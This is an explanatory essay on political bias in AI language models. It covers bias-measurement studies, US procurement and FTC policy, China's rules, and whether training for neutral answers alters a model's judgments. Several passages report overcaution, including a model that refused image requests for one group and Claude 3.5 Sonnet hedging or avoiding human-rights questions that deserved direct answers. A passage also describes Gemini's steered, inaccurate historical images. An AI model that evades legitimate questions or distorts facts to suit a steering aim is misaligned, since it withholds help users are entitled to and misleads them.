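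### Questionnaires, wording and language

Researchers have also given models political questionnaires designed for people. In a popular one, the Political Compass Test, the user agrees or disagrees with a list of propositions and receives a score on an economic axis and a social axis. The center of each axis depends on which propositions the designers chose, so a score of zero may not match the middle of opinion in any country.

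The results can also depend on details unrelated to politics. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* discusses an early paper in which ChatGPT gave its own views and those of an average Democrat and an average Republican. The paper found that ChatGPT's own views resembled the Democrat's. When another researcher, Colin Fraser, reversed the order of the two parties, ChatGPT agreed with the Republican most of the time.

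Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, instructions, answer format, option order and other features. Most of the models' average scores across these combinations fell in the libertarian-left quadrant. These averages are more trustworthy than any single run, because the instructions, language and answer format each moved the scores considerably.

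Amayuelas and colleagues found a large effect of language using a different method, which takes its baseline from the model itself. Eleven models wrote about 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. Some passages argued for a position, some argued against it, and some were meant to be neutral. For each combination of model, topic and language, the team trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for the position from those against it, then checked where the neutral passages fell between the two. If a model's "neutral" passages on immigration resemble its own arguments for one side, the model leans toward that side.

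The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also shifted in similar ways. Each model's pattern across languages and topics correlated with the average pattern of the other ten, with a mean correlation of 0.61. A model's measured lean in English may therefore be a poor guide to its lean in another language, and switching to a competitor would not remove the difference between languages.

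### How models rank moral concerns

A model's political lean may also show in the moral concerns it puts first. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, applied moral foundations theory to leading commercial models and found that most ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, as liberals tend to. The team also compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that fine-tuning generally strengthened the liberal lean.

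The models in that study date from mid-2025 or earlier. In 2026, Christian and colleagues studied reward models and found that each family favored a mixture of concerns from both groups, which doesn't fit the pattern. Reward models don't talk to users, so this doesn't refute the finding about chatbots, but it does mean that the ranking is not a fixed feature of language models. It may not hold for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which would need to be tested.

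Even a model that ranks care and fairness first need not lean left on a particular issue. The Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty, for example, left out the victims' families and deterrence. Sympathy for bereaved families and the wish to protect future victims are both forms of care, so the model could have presented the conservative case fairly without giving more weight to loyalty, authority or purity.

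### Comparing the tests

The companies' results vary a great deal from one test to another.

| Company | Left-only answers in the Post's test, 2026 | Slant perceived by Americans, spring 2025 | Even-handedness on paired prompts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | Strongest left-leaning slant | 89% (GPT-5) |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | Second-strongest left-leaning slant | 96% (Grok 4) |
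| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Indistinguishable from neutral | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Some of the variation comes from differences between versions of a model, and some comes from how bias is measured. Grok did nearly as well as Gemini on paired prompts in the same year that Americans rated Grok's answers among the most left-leaning. Evidently, Grok could argue well for either side on request and still favor the left otherwise.

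In another test, Grok even leaned the other way. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about elections, geopolitics and other news. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the biased answers from the first three favored the left, while Grok's mostly favored the right. This result is compatible with a left-leaning average on domestic policy, because the questions were about news and the direction applies only to answers that Forum AI had already judged biased. Still, it makes it risky to describe Grok, or any model, as leaning one way in general.

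Most other models show strong evidence of a left-leaning tendency on American political questions, drawn from newspaper counts, ordinary people of both parties, and questionnaires, which have different weaknesses. The size of the tendency depends on how it is measured. For GPT-5.5 alone, the share of left-leaning or left-only answers ranges from about 16% to 80%, depending on the instructions, the questions and the definition, and no single figure is the true one.

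These figures also don't measure whether the models are making mistakes. GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty in the Post's test, and the Post would have labeled the answer left-leaning however good or bad its reasons were. Forum AI did check facts, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections and in nearly 52% of Grok's. But an answer can be wrong without favoring a party, so these error rates don't show that a political lean caused the errors. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) tested for a connection by comparing models' positions on political questionnaires with their mistakes when classifying texts, including texts with extreme political bias. It found no statistically significant relationship. The test could have missed a weak connection, and classifying texts is a narrow task, but a developer who moved a model's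 questionnaire score to the center would have no reason to expect fewer classification mistakes.

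## What governments ask for when they ask for neutral AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells US agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". When users ask for factual information or analysis, the truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

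The order applies only to what agencies buy, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A buyer may normally specify what it wants. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that object strongly to the administration's wider policy, concede that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government procures. An agency that uses a model to draft letters to citizens has good reason to avoid one that favors a party, since it expects its employees not to favor one in their work.

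The order also describes three real failures. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Google's Gemini did this in February 2024. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for cases where a range was wrong. Supporters of the order are right that deliberate steering produced false outputs. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups, so it treated similar requests differently.

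In the remaining example, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. This is a bad moral judgment rather than a factual error or unequal treatment, and a model that set out both sides would not be much better. The government has to make its own moral judgment to count this answer as a failure.

### Ideas that the order names

The order's opening section lists what DEI includes. Some items are practices, such as distorting facts about race or sex, and others are concepts: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". The neutrality principle itself mentions only DEI, but anyone who wants to know what DEI means there will turn to that list.

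It is less clear what is wrong with "incorporation" of a concept such as systemic racism than with distorting a fact. Systemic racism is roughly the idea that institutions can disadvantage a racial group even if nobody in them intends to. Whether a particular court system does so is partly a factual question, and a model could get it wrong by answering either yes or no. If officials treat the concept itself as a sign of ideology, a model can be judged biased for using the term in a true sentence.

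All the ideas the order names are associated with the left. A model that promoted a right-wing dogma would also violate the requirement to be nonpartisan, but the order gives vendors no example of one. This is unsurprising on Kelly's account of bias, since the administration rejects the ideas it named.

The document that implements the order leaves out the names. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-26-04, restates the neutrality principle without "such as DEI". Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money. The order still applies, so a cautious vendor can't ignore its list of names.

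### Leans that nobody intended

A ban on judgments that developers "intentionally encode" fits the Gemini pictures much better than it fits a political lean learned from training text. Most of the base models that Ceron and colleagues examined already had political stances resembling those in their training text. If a model argues against the death penalty because most of its training text does, nobody intentionally encoded that judgment.

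The order's demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" is not explicitly limited to intended political leans, so an official could hold a vendor responsible for an unintended one. The vendor could reply that a model repeating patterns it has learned does not "manipulate" its answers. It is also unclear what the order implies for a developer who measures a lean, understands its source and releases the model anyway.

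On the lenient reading, a developer is safer leaving a model's learned political lean alone than removing it. To remove it, the developer has to decide which topics are open and which positions deserve equal standing, and then train the model accordingly. Suppose a company trains its model to give equal support to keeping and abolishing the death penalty, but not to keeping and abolishing slavery. Both decisions are sensible, but both are value judgments that the company intentionally encoded. The lean it removed was unintentional and was not forbidden on this reading.

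### Judgments that users prompt or can find

The exception for prompted judgments allows a model to write a one-sided speech against the death penalty when a user requests one. It may also apply when a user asks for the model's own view, since that request prompts a judgment. If so, the order would permit a model to condemn the death penalty when asked, but not to add an unrequested condemnation to a summary of sentencing law.

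The exception for "readily accessible" judgments is broader. The order instructs the budget office to let vendors comply with the neutrality principle by being transparent about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A company that openly trained its model to oppose the death penalty might therefore satisfy the ban on encoded judgments, though it would still have to argue that the model was a neutral tool.

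The transparency exception matters for moral views that most people want a model to keep. OpenAI's published rules direct its models to state clearly that slavery is wrong. This is a deliberate value judgment that would have been partisan in 1860. A developer relying only on the word "neutral" would have to argue that the judgment was not ideological. Under the exception, it could keep the judgment by publishing it.

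Disclosure also addresses one of the better arguments for the order, which is that companies can't be held accountable for value choices they hide. If a company quietly decides what a model will treat as settled, neither the agency nor the citizen who receives the agency's letter can object. But a company can disclose only what it knows. A system prompt shows what the developer told the model to do and may reveal nothing about a lean the model picked up from its training text, which only testing can find.

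### When truth-seeking and neutrality conflict

The two principles diverge when a finding supports one political side. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office reviewed 28 studies of death sentencing. In 82% of them, the victim's race influenced who faced a capital charge or received a death sentence, and people who killed white victims were at greater risk. The results for the defendant's race were mixed.

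Suppose a federal employee asks a model whether there is systemic racism in the use of the death penalty. A truthful answer would report both results, say how old they are and explain what people mean by the term. A vendor worried about the order might instead train the model to avoid the term, or to reply that people disagree about whether race matters. That reply would present a repeated finding as an opinion while sounding neutral, a false equivalence that Goldfarb and colleagues count as a failure.

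The order does not rank truth-seeking and neutrality. One sensible way to reconcile them is to apply truth-seeking to factual claims and neutrality to whatever the facts leave open. The model would then report the racial disparities without adding that they make the death penalty unjust. The order neither requires nor forbids this approach. In his memo, Vought observes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. That is true, but it is an easy case because such a tool rarely has to discuss politics. The memo gives no guidance for a single answer that involves both principles, so the outcome depends on the individual official.

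### From principles to contracts

M-26-04 puts the principles into practice mainly by requiring documents. Every agency buying a language model must request four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, materials for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also request system prompts, details of content filters, and results of bias tests. The memo suggests paired prompts on political topics as one test. Agencies can also ask for a list of changes the vendor made to comply with any government other than the US federal government, so state governments would count.

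The order and the memo combine three of the norms that a political lean may violate: fit with the evidence, equal treatment of the sides, and honesty about what the developer has done. A vendor could do well on one and badly on another, and the memo sets no passing score. Neither document requires a model to match public opinion, and the memo does not mention a political center.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

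The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, spent most of 2026 writing a standard clause for AI purchases. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026), the March draft named DEI as an "ideological dogma" that systems may not favor. The June draft, according to another firm, Jenner & Block, removed the reference to DEI but made the duty stricter. It also listed ways ideological content might enter a model, including fine-tuning and the selection of training data. That list would have covered more of the causes of a learned political lean than the order's ban on intentional encoding appears to cover.

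The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and most of the neutrality language is gone. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users seek factual information or analysis, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

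| Version of the GSA clause | What the contractor had to do | Treatment of ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the principles | Barred favoring ideological dogmas and named DEI |
| June 2026 draft | "Ensure" compliance | Barred favoring "ideological dogma" in general, by any of several listed methods |
| Final clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity | No ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

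The final clause still addresses neutrality through the government's right to test. Agencies may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of a model at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), a report on reactions to the clause, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. The word "unsolicited" resembles the order's exception for prompted judgments, so a requested essay against the death penalty should be acceptable. It is unclear whether an answer about sentencing law could include an unrequested paragraph about racial disparities.

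A contractor may also still have to supply documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA cut the list of principles from the clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, told Will that the shorter version leaves less room for political misuse, but that an official could still try to pressure a vendor. That seems right, because the final clause defines the vendor's duty more clearly than the June draft did but gives the government a vaguely defined power.

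GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its own purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again. The clause does not repeal the order, which requires agencies to require compliance with both principles in their contracts for language models.

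The Pentagon has stayed closer to the order. On October 20, the day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent purchasing officials a memo that describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the attached templates help officials decide which documents to demand, set out what vendors should submit, and supply contract language for enforcing the principles. Military departments may adapt the wording to the risks of each purchase. The same model could therefore be required to be neutral under a Pentagon contract but only be tested for unsolicited ideology under a contract that uses the GSA clause.

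### Undisclosed steering as deception

In July 2026 the administration moved to extend its policy from the AI it buys to AI that companies sell to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on how the law against deceptive business practices applies to AI. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

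The law firm ZwillGen explains the reasoning in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026). AI companies tell consumers, through their advertising and the nature of the product, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers rely on this and rarely check the answers. A company that steers a model toward another objective without telling them deliberately gives them something worse than they expect, and so may be deceiving them. The law firm Steptoe quotes the FTC's example of a developer who trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".

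Inside Privacy (2026), a legal blog, notes that the FTC distinguishes steering from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. A learned lean that the developer did not aim for seems not to count as steering either. As with the order, disclosure matters. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) allows companies to avoid deception by being truthful about a model's aims, if they make clear that those aims differ from what consumers requested or would expect.

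The proposal also targets state laws. Colorado's AI law can make companies liable when customers' use of their systems produces discriminatory results, and the FTC (2026) argues that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. *Public Comment re* (Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño, 2026), a submission from the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees that state AI laws raise free speech problems.

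In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) gives the FTC more credit than most critics do. He argues that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if a company designed it to pursue objectives they would not reasonably expect. He also agrees that a good motive, such as promoting equality, does not excuse a company for misleading people.

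Sayyed objects to the FTC's evidence and its inconsistency. The FTC cites a figure that consumers accept more than 90% of answers without checking them, which shows that they trust the answers but doesn't show what they believe about how developers train the models. Its main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is a single news story about an employee's remarks. Its examples of improper steering all run in one political direction, and it exempts refusals made for cybersecurity, even though an undisclosed refusal also frustrates the user. Sayyed recommends applying the same rule to every undisclosed objective, whatever its politics, but only when there is evidence that consumers expect something else and that the difference matters to them. This would keep the accountability that supporters want without requiring the FTC to decide which objectives are ideological.

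### The missing baseline

A developer can suppress a model's accuracy only if there is a more accurate version to start with. Public Knowledge and its partners reply that there is no "unaltered" model for a developer to return to. Even a pretrained model imitates false text along with true, and developers must make many more choices to turn it into a useful assistant. ZwillGen similarly regards neutrality as a target that engineers have to build toward.

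ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. The question has no single accurate answer against which to judge these lists.

The objection defeats the idea that a model is truthful until somebody interferes with it, but steering can still make a model less accurate. Gemini's images of Vikings were wrong because they did not match what Vikings looked like, which we can tell without consulting an unaltered Gemini. For factual questions, the evidence can serve as the baseline, as Sayyed accepts. He would apply the FTC's theory only to verifiable claims, not to advice, persuasive essays or contested judgments, which often have no single best answer.

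Critics also dispute the assumption that correcting bias makes a model less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* calls that assumption false. ZwillGen's best example is facial recognition. Early systems trained mostly on white men's faces worked poorly for women and people with darker skin, and developers made them more accurate overall by correcting this. But a face match is either right or wrong, so this success does not show that correcting a model's views on the death penalty would improve them. The Viking and facial recognition examples suggest that the effect on accuracy has to be checked case by case.

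The lack of a baseline is also a problem for opponents of equalizing stances. They worry that equalizing would distort a model's moral judgment, but that judgment is already the product of selected text, paid raters and company rules. They therefore have to show that equalizing would make the judgment worse, not just that it would change it.

### The First Amendment argument

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Court reasoned that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech, and that the government may not step in "to ‘un-bias’ what it thinks biased".

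Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about a model's training data, what training rewards and what instructions the model follows, because these choices shape its output much as an editor's choices shape a newspaper. They regard the FTC's proposal as viewpoint discrimination because an accuracy rule requires officials to judge whether a model's output was right, and because the FTC's examples single out one side's ideas. They compare it to an agency ordering newspapers to drop an undisclosed ideology or print a prominent disclaimer, and they warn that a later FTC could use the same power against model output about climate science or vaccines.

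The argument is weakest where it moves from platforms to models. As Sayyed notes, *Moody* did not decide whether the Constitution protects the training of AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that if a platform leaves decisions to a language model, it is an open question whether a human being with free speech rights has made an expressive choice.

Barrett's doubt has more force when a model learned its lean from data than when a company chose it. A company that writes down that its model should condemn slavery has clearly made an expressive choice. It is much harder to say whose opinion a model expresses when it leans left on immigration because of patterns in web text that nobody chose for that purpose. Yet the order and the FTC proposal mainly target deliberate choices, where the free speech argument is strongest, and may not cover leans learned from data.

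Under this argument, the government may have no power to make a private company correct its model, even if the model plainly leans left and the lean is a fault. The government could still refuse to buy the model, punish specific false claims in advertising, or perhaps require factual disclosures. Public Knowledge and its partners think a requirement to publish system prompts might survive in court, because the text already exists and the company would not have to describe its own values as a departure from accuracy.

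### Official values as the standard in China

China's government requires generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold the "core socialist values", rather than to be neutral between political positions. These values are an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony as well as freedom, equality and democracy. The requirement is in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. The measures also ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms the country's image. They require developers to work against discrimination and to improve accuracy, but the bans apply even to accurate answers.

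A Chinese technical standard from 2024 is testable in a way that the American principles are not. Developers need a set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They need another set of at least 500 that it should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse all political questions.

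When official values are the baseline, a model with the wrong view of the Communist Party fails whether its developer deliberately trained it to hold that view or it absorbed the view from foreign websites. Disclosing the view would not help. The rule also doesn't address many other leans. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, comes from a Chinese company and still leaned left in *The Washington Post*'s test.

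Conformity is a poor standard for moral judgment because it makes the government's current position the test of whether a model is right. In 1857 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress had no power to keep slavery out of the territories. A model bound to official values would have had to defend the ruling, however strong the arguments against it. The American order does not require such conformity, and its truth-seeking principle gives vendors some grounds to resist it. But the order does not define "ideological dogma", and an official who applied the phrase to whatever the administration rejects would be using a standard much like China's.

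## Neutral answers, neutral judgments, and whether changing one changes the other

A judge who thinks the death penalty is wrong can preside over a capital trial without telling the jury so. A civics teacher can spend an hour on the arguments for and against the death penalty without revealing her own view. Both keep their opinions and would share them with a friend who asked. Those opinions may also still influence what they do, for instance when the teacher decides which arguments are good enough to cover.

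A developer could train a model to behave like the teacher. It would give neutral answers, which present contested positions fairly without endorsing one, but it would still reach a verdict if asked to reason to one. Or the developer could try to give the model neutral judgments, so that even when asked for a verdict, it had no tendency to find one side's position better. A user often can't tell these models apart, because either could reply that there are serious arguments on both sides.

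Here, a model keeps a view if it gives a verdict when a task requires one, for example when it has to choose between two draft sentencing policies or decide whether an essay's argument succeeds. If those verdicts are fairly stable and respond to reasons, the model has a judgment that an intervention could distort.

If developers can make a model's answers neutral without changing its judgments, much of the critics' worry about distortion goes away. Suppose a model in 1860 judged slavery to be wrong but declined to tell users so. It would have failed them, but if a developer had lifted the restriction, the model would have condemned slavery. If its judgment had also been neutral, lifting the restriction would not have produced a condemnation.

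### Eight approximations of neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be completely neutral, because a moderate position is still a position and taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. But they agree with the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. The right-hand column below adds what a developer would have to change for each one.

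| Approximation | What happens when a user asks about the death penalty | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Answers |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts, such as which states allow it | Answers |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out every reasonable position | Answers, which depend on a judgment about what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its answer as slanted | Only the label |
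| Uniform neutrality | Liberal and conservative users get the same answer | Answers that vary with the user |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets an answer that fits the user's own politics | Answers, or judgments if the developer trains separate models |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leans | Nothing in the model |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leans | The range of models available |

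None of the eight formal definitions in Fisher and colleagues' scheme requires a model to find both sides equally convincing. The definitions concern outputs, descriptions of bias, or the match between users and models. For example, if M(x) is the model's output for input x, refusal means M(x) = ∅, or no output. Avoidance means the output lies more than some distance k from the answer the user wanted. Uniform neutrality means M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where K and L are different sets of background information, such as a user's location in Texas or California.

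Reasonable pluralism depends on the model or its developer having moral judgment. An answer that sets out the cases for keeping and abolishing the death penalty will probably leave out the case for executing pickpockets, which was the law in England until 1808. Somebody has to decide that this position is no longer reasonable. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that "reasonable" is a contentious word and that giving weak positions equal treatment can mislead users. A model with no moral judgment would need a list of reasonable positions from its developer, and would have no way to assess a position the list did not cover.

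The team also tested models' responses and found that GPT-4o presented several perspectives on 99.3% of political opinion questions, as the researchers wanted. They wrote another 48 items based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose fourth article bans slavery, and thought these deserved direct answers. GPT-4o answered them directly 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives in 68.8% of its responses to these items and avoided the question in another 16.7%.

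Perhaps a habit of balance that suits contested politics had spread to human rights. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's training for caution was responsible, but they did not compare versions of Claude with and without that training. The labels are also rough, because GPT-4o assigned them and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement. Both models are now old. The test also measured only their answers, and Claude might have condemned slavery firmly if asked to reason to a conclusion.

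### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. If a user asks directly for its view on a hot-button issue, Claude may decline to give one while acknowledging that it has one, which the constitution calls "professional reticence". A commentary in Lawfare identifies this approach as Rawls's political liberalism, which looks for principles that citizens with different worldviews can all accept. So the rule is based on a moral view about how to treat people who disagree.

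Anthropic gives Claude more freedom on ethics in general. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the company trains Claude to be "broadly good" and to reason about what that means in different circumstances. Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, told Axios that people do disagree about ethics, but that people across cultures share some ethics, such as a dislike of being manipulated.

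Reticence and judgment are easier to separate in a document than in training. Anthropic has published some of the character traits it has rewarded since early 2024. One includes the line "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion" on topics such as abortion, which a model could follow while still having an opinion. Another calls for answers from which "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A model could meet that standard by hiding its political lean or by no longer having one. In an update before the 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic described the same two methods, rewarding responses that reflect chosen traits and then reinforcing those traits with a system prompt.

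OpenAI's rules leave it less clear whether the model has a view to withhold. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives two acceptable replies to a user who asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. The model can say it has no opinions on the matter, or it can call the topic complex and summarize both sides. If a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, it may flip an imaginary coin. But the Model Spec also rejects "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity. A model asked whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war should answer "Yes". Executive Order 14319 includes the same scenario in its complaints about AI models.

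OpenAI published a reorganized version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says objectivity is still the default. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it has guessed what they prefer. OpenAI admits that its current models do not fully follow the new rules.

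In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He contrasts its rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the gap between the two documents has widened. He quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants or what future society should choose. The model may point out what a user has overlooked but should leave the decision to the user.

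Both companies want the model to have good moral judgment and to limit when it volunteers that judgment, but neither asks for the judgments themselves to be neutral. Honesty is one reason to prefer Anthropic's wording. If a model reliably favors abolishing the death penalty when it reasons to a verdict, "I have no opinion" is misleading, but it can truthfully say "I'd rather not take a side" whether or not it has a view. These are the companies' aims, however, and whether training makes a model withhold its views or stop having them depends on what the training changes.

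### How the interventions work

The simplest intervention is an instruction to be even-handed, for example in a system prompt. The model processes the instruction as part of its input, which changes its activations (the temporary numbers it computes during a conversation) but not its weights (the lasting numbers set by training). If the developer deletes the instruction, the model goes back to its earlier behavior.

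Instructions can still have large effects while they are in place. In the rerun of *The Washington Post*'s test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave far fewer left-only answers without the newspaper's system prompt. An instruction can also affect more than the developer intended. If a developer instructs the model to treat all moral views as equally valid, a user who asks about reporting an abusive employer may get worse advice, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

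Fine-tuning on balanced answers does change the weights. As in pretraining, the model predicts the next word, and the cost of each prediction is

cost = −log(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

If the example continues with "However" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. If the probability was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. Training adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and repeats this over many examples.

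The training loss doesn't measure what the model would conclude if asked to judge. Suppose a developer trains a model on 2,000 balanced answers about the death penalty, abortion and other disputed issues. The model could fit them equally well by learning to withhold its verdicts when the parties disagree or by learning that no moral argument outweighs any other. Only the second lesson would change its condemnation of slavery. To find out which lesson the model learned, the developer has to test it on questions that are not in the examples.

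Training with rewards has the same problem, because the reward usually depends on the text of the answer. A reticent model and an indifferent one get the same score if they write the same answer. Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the main model unchanged and adding a separate filter. Fisher and colleagues suggest one that detects political questions and sends them to an avoidant model. This protects the main model's judgment, but if the filter mistakes a question about forced labor for a partisan one, the user would still get an evasive answer.

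A third method, activation steering, acts on the internal numbers directly. Yu and colleagues recorded activations while models read short scenarios about, for example, violations of care. They averaged these, subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. To steer the model, they added a multiple of it to the activations h at a chosen layer:

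h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward the concept and a negative one pushes it away. The weights stay the same, so setting α to zero restores the original model.

The same arithmetic shows how removing a political lean could affect moral concerns. Suppose p is a direction for favoring the left and m is the direction for care, both of length 1. Pushing the activations by α along p changes the reading along m by α × (m · p), where m · p is the cosine of the angle between them. If the directions are perpendicular, the cosine is 0 and the reading for care does not change. If the cosine is 0.3, a push of 10 units away from the left lowers the reading by 3. This is only a first estimate, because later layers could strengthen or weaken the effect. Yu and colleagues built directions for the five moral foundations and for social norms, but not for political sides, so their results do not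 include this cosine.

### Evidence that moral and political tendencies are linked

Several experiments suggest that the cosine may not be zero. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2, a moral profile made up of questionnaire answers that endorsed or rejected a value. The models then responded to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. The table shows how much the average score changed when the profile endorsed a value instead of rejecting it, on axes from −10 to 10. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or toward social authoritarianism.

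| Value | Economic shift, own answers | Social shift, own answers | Economic shift, predicting another person | Social shift, predicting another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −5.86 | −4.94 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −6.43 | −4.82 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 | +1.80 | +6.64 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 | +2.84 | +7.53 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 | +0.03 | +5.31 |

These shifts are large. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results, also moved the models 2.35 toward the economic right and 1.95 toward authoritarianism. Utilitarianism is not tied to any party, so the link between moral and political answers extends beyond the values that pollsters already associate with a party.

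But the two right-hand columns suggest a less worrying explanation. For those columns, the researchers asked each model to predict the answers of a person with the given moral profile, and the shifts were about as large or larger. A model can predict that people who value authority tend to be socially conservative even if its own moral judgment doesn't depend on its politics. The experiment does not show whether the models' "own" answers came from anything more than this association. The researchers also compared endorsing a value with rejecting it outright, and a developer who wants balance is unlikely to make a model reject care.

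The critics' worry requires the opposite effect, of politics on moral judgment. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*. They gave four models personas that combined a political ideology with an age, gender, country, social class and personality. The models then judged 131 relationship disputes from Reddit on a scale from 1 (the person telling the story is to blame) to 5 (the others are). Ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the storyteller most, and libertarian-left personas least.

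The personas changed how much blame the models assigned more than whom they blamed. GPT-4o's average with no persona was 2.86, leaning slightly toward blaming the storyteller, and the average for every persona group was also below 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern, but Alibaba's Qwen3 did not. The researchers chose disputes on which people had split evenly, so a shift in either direction is not obviously a mistake.

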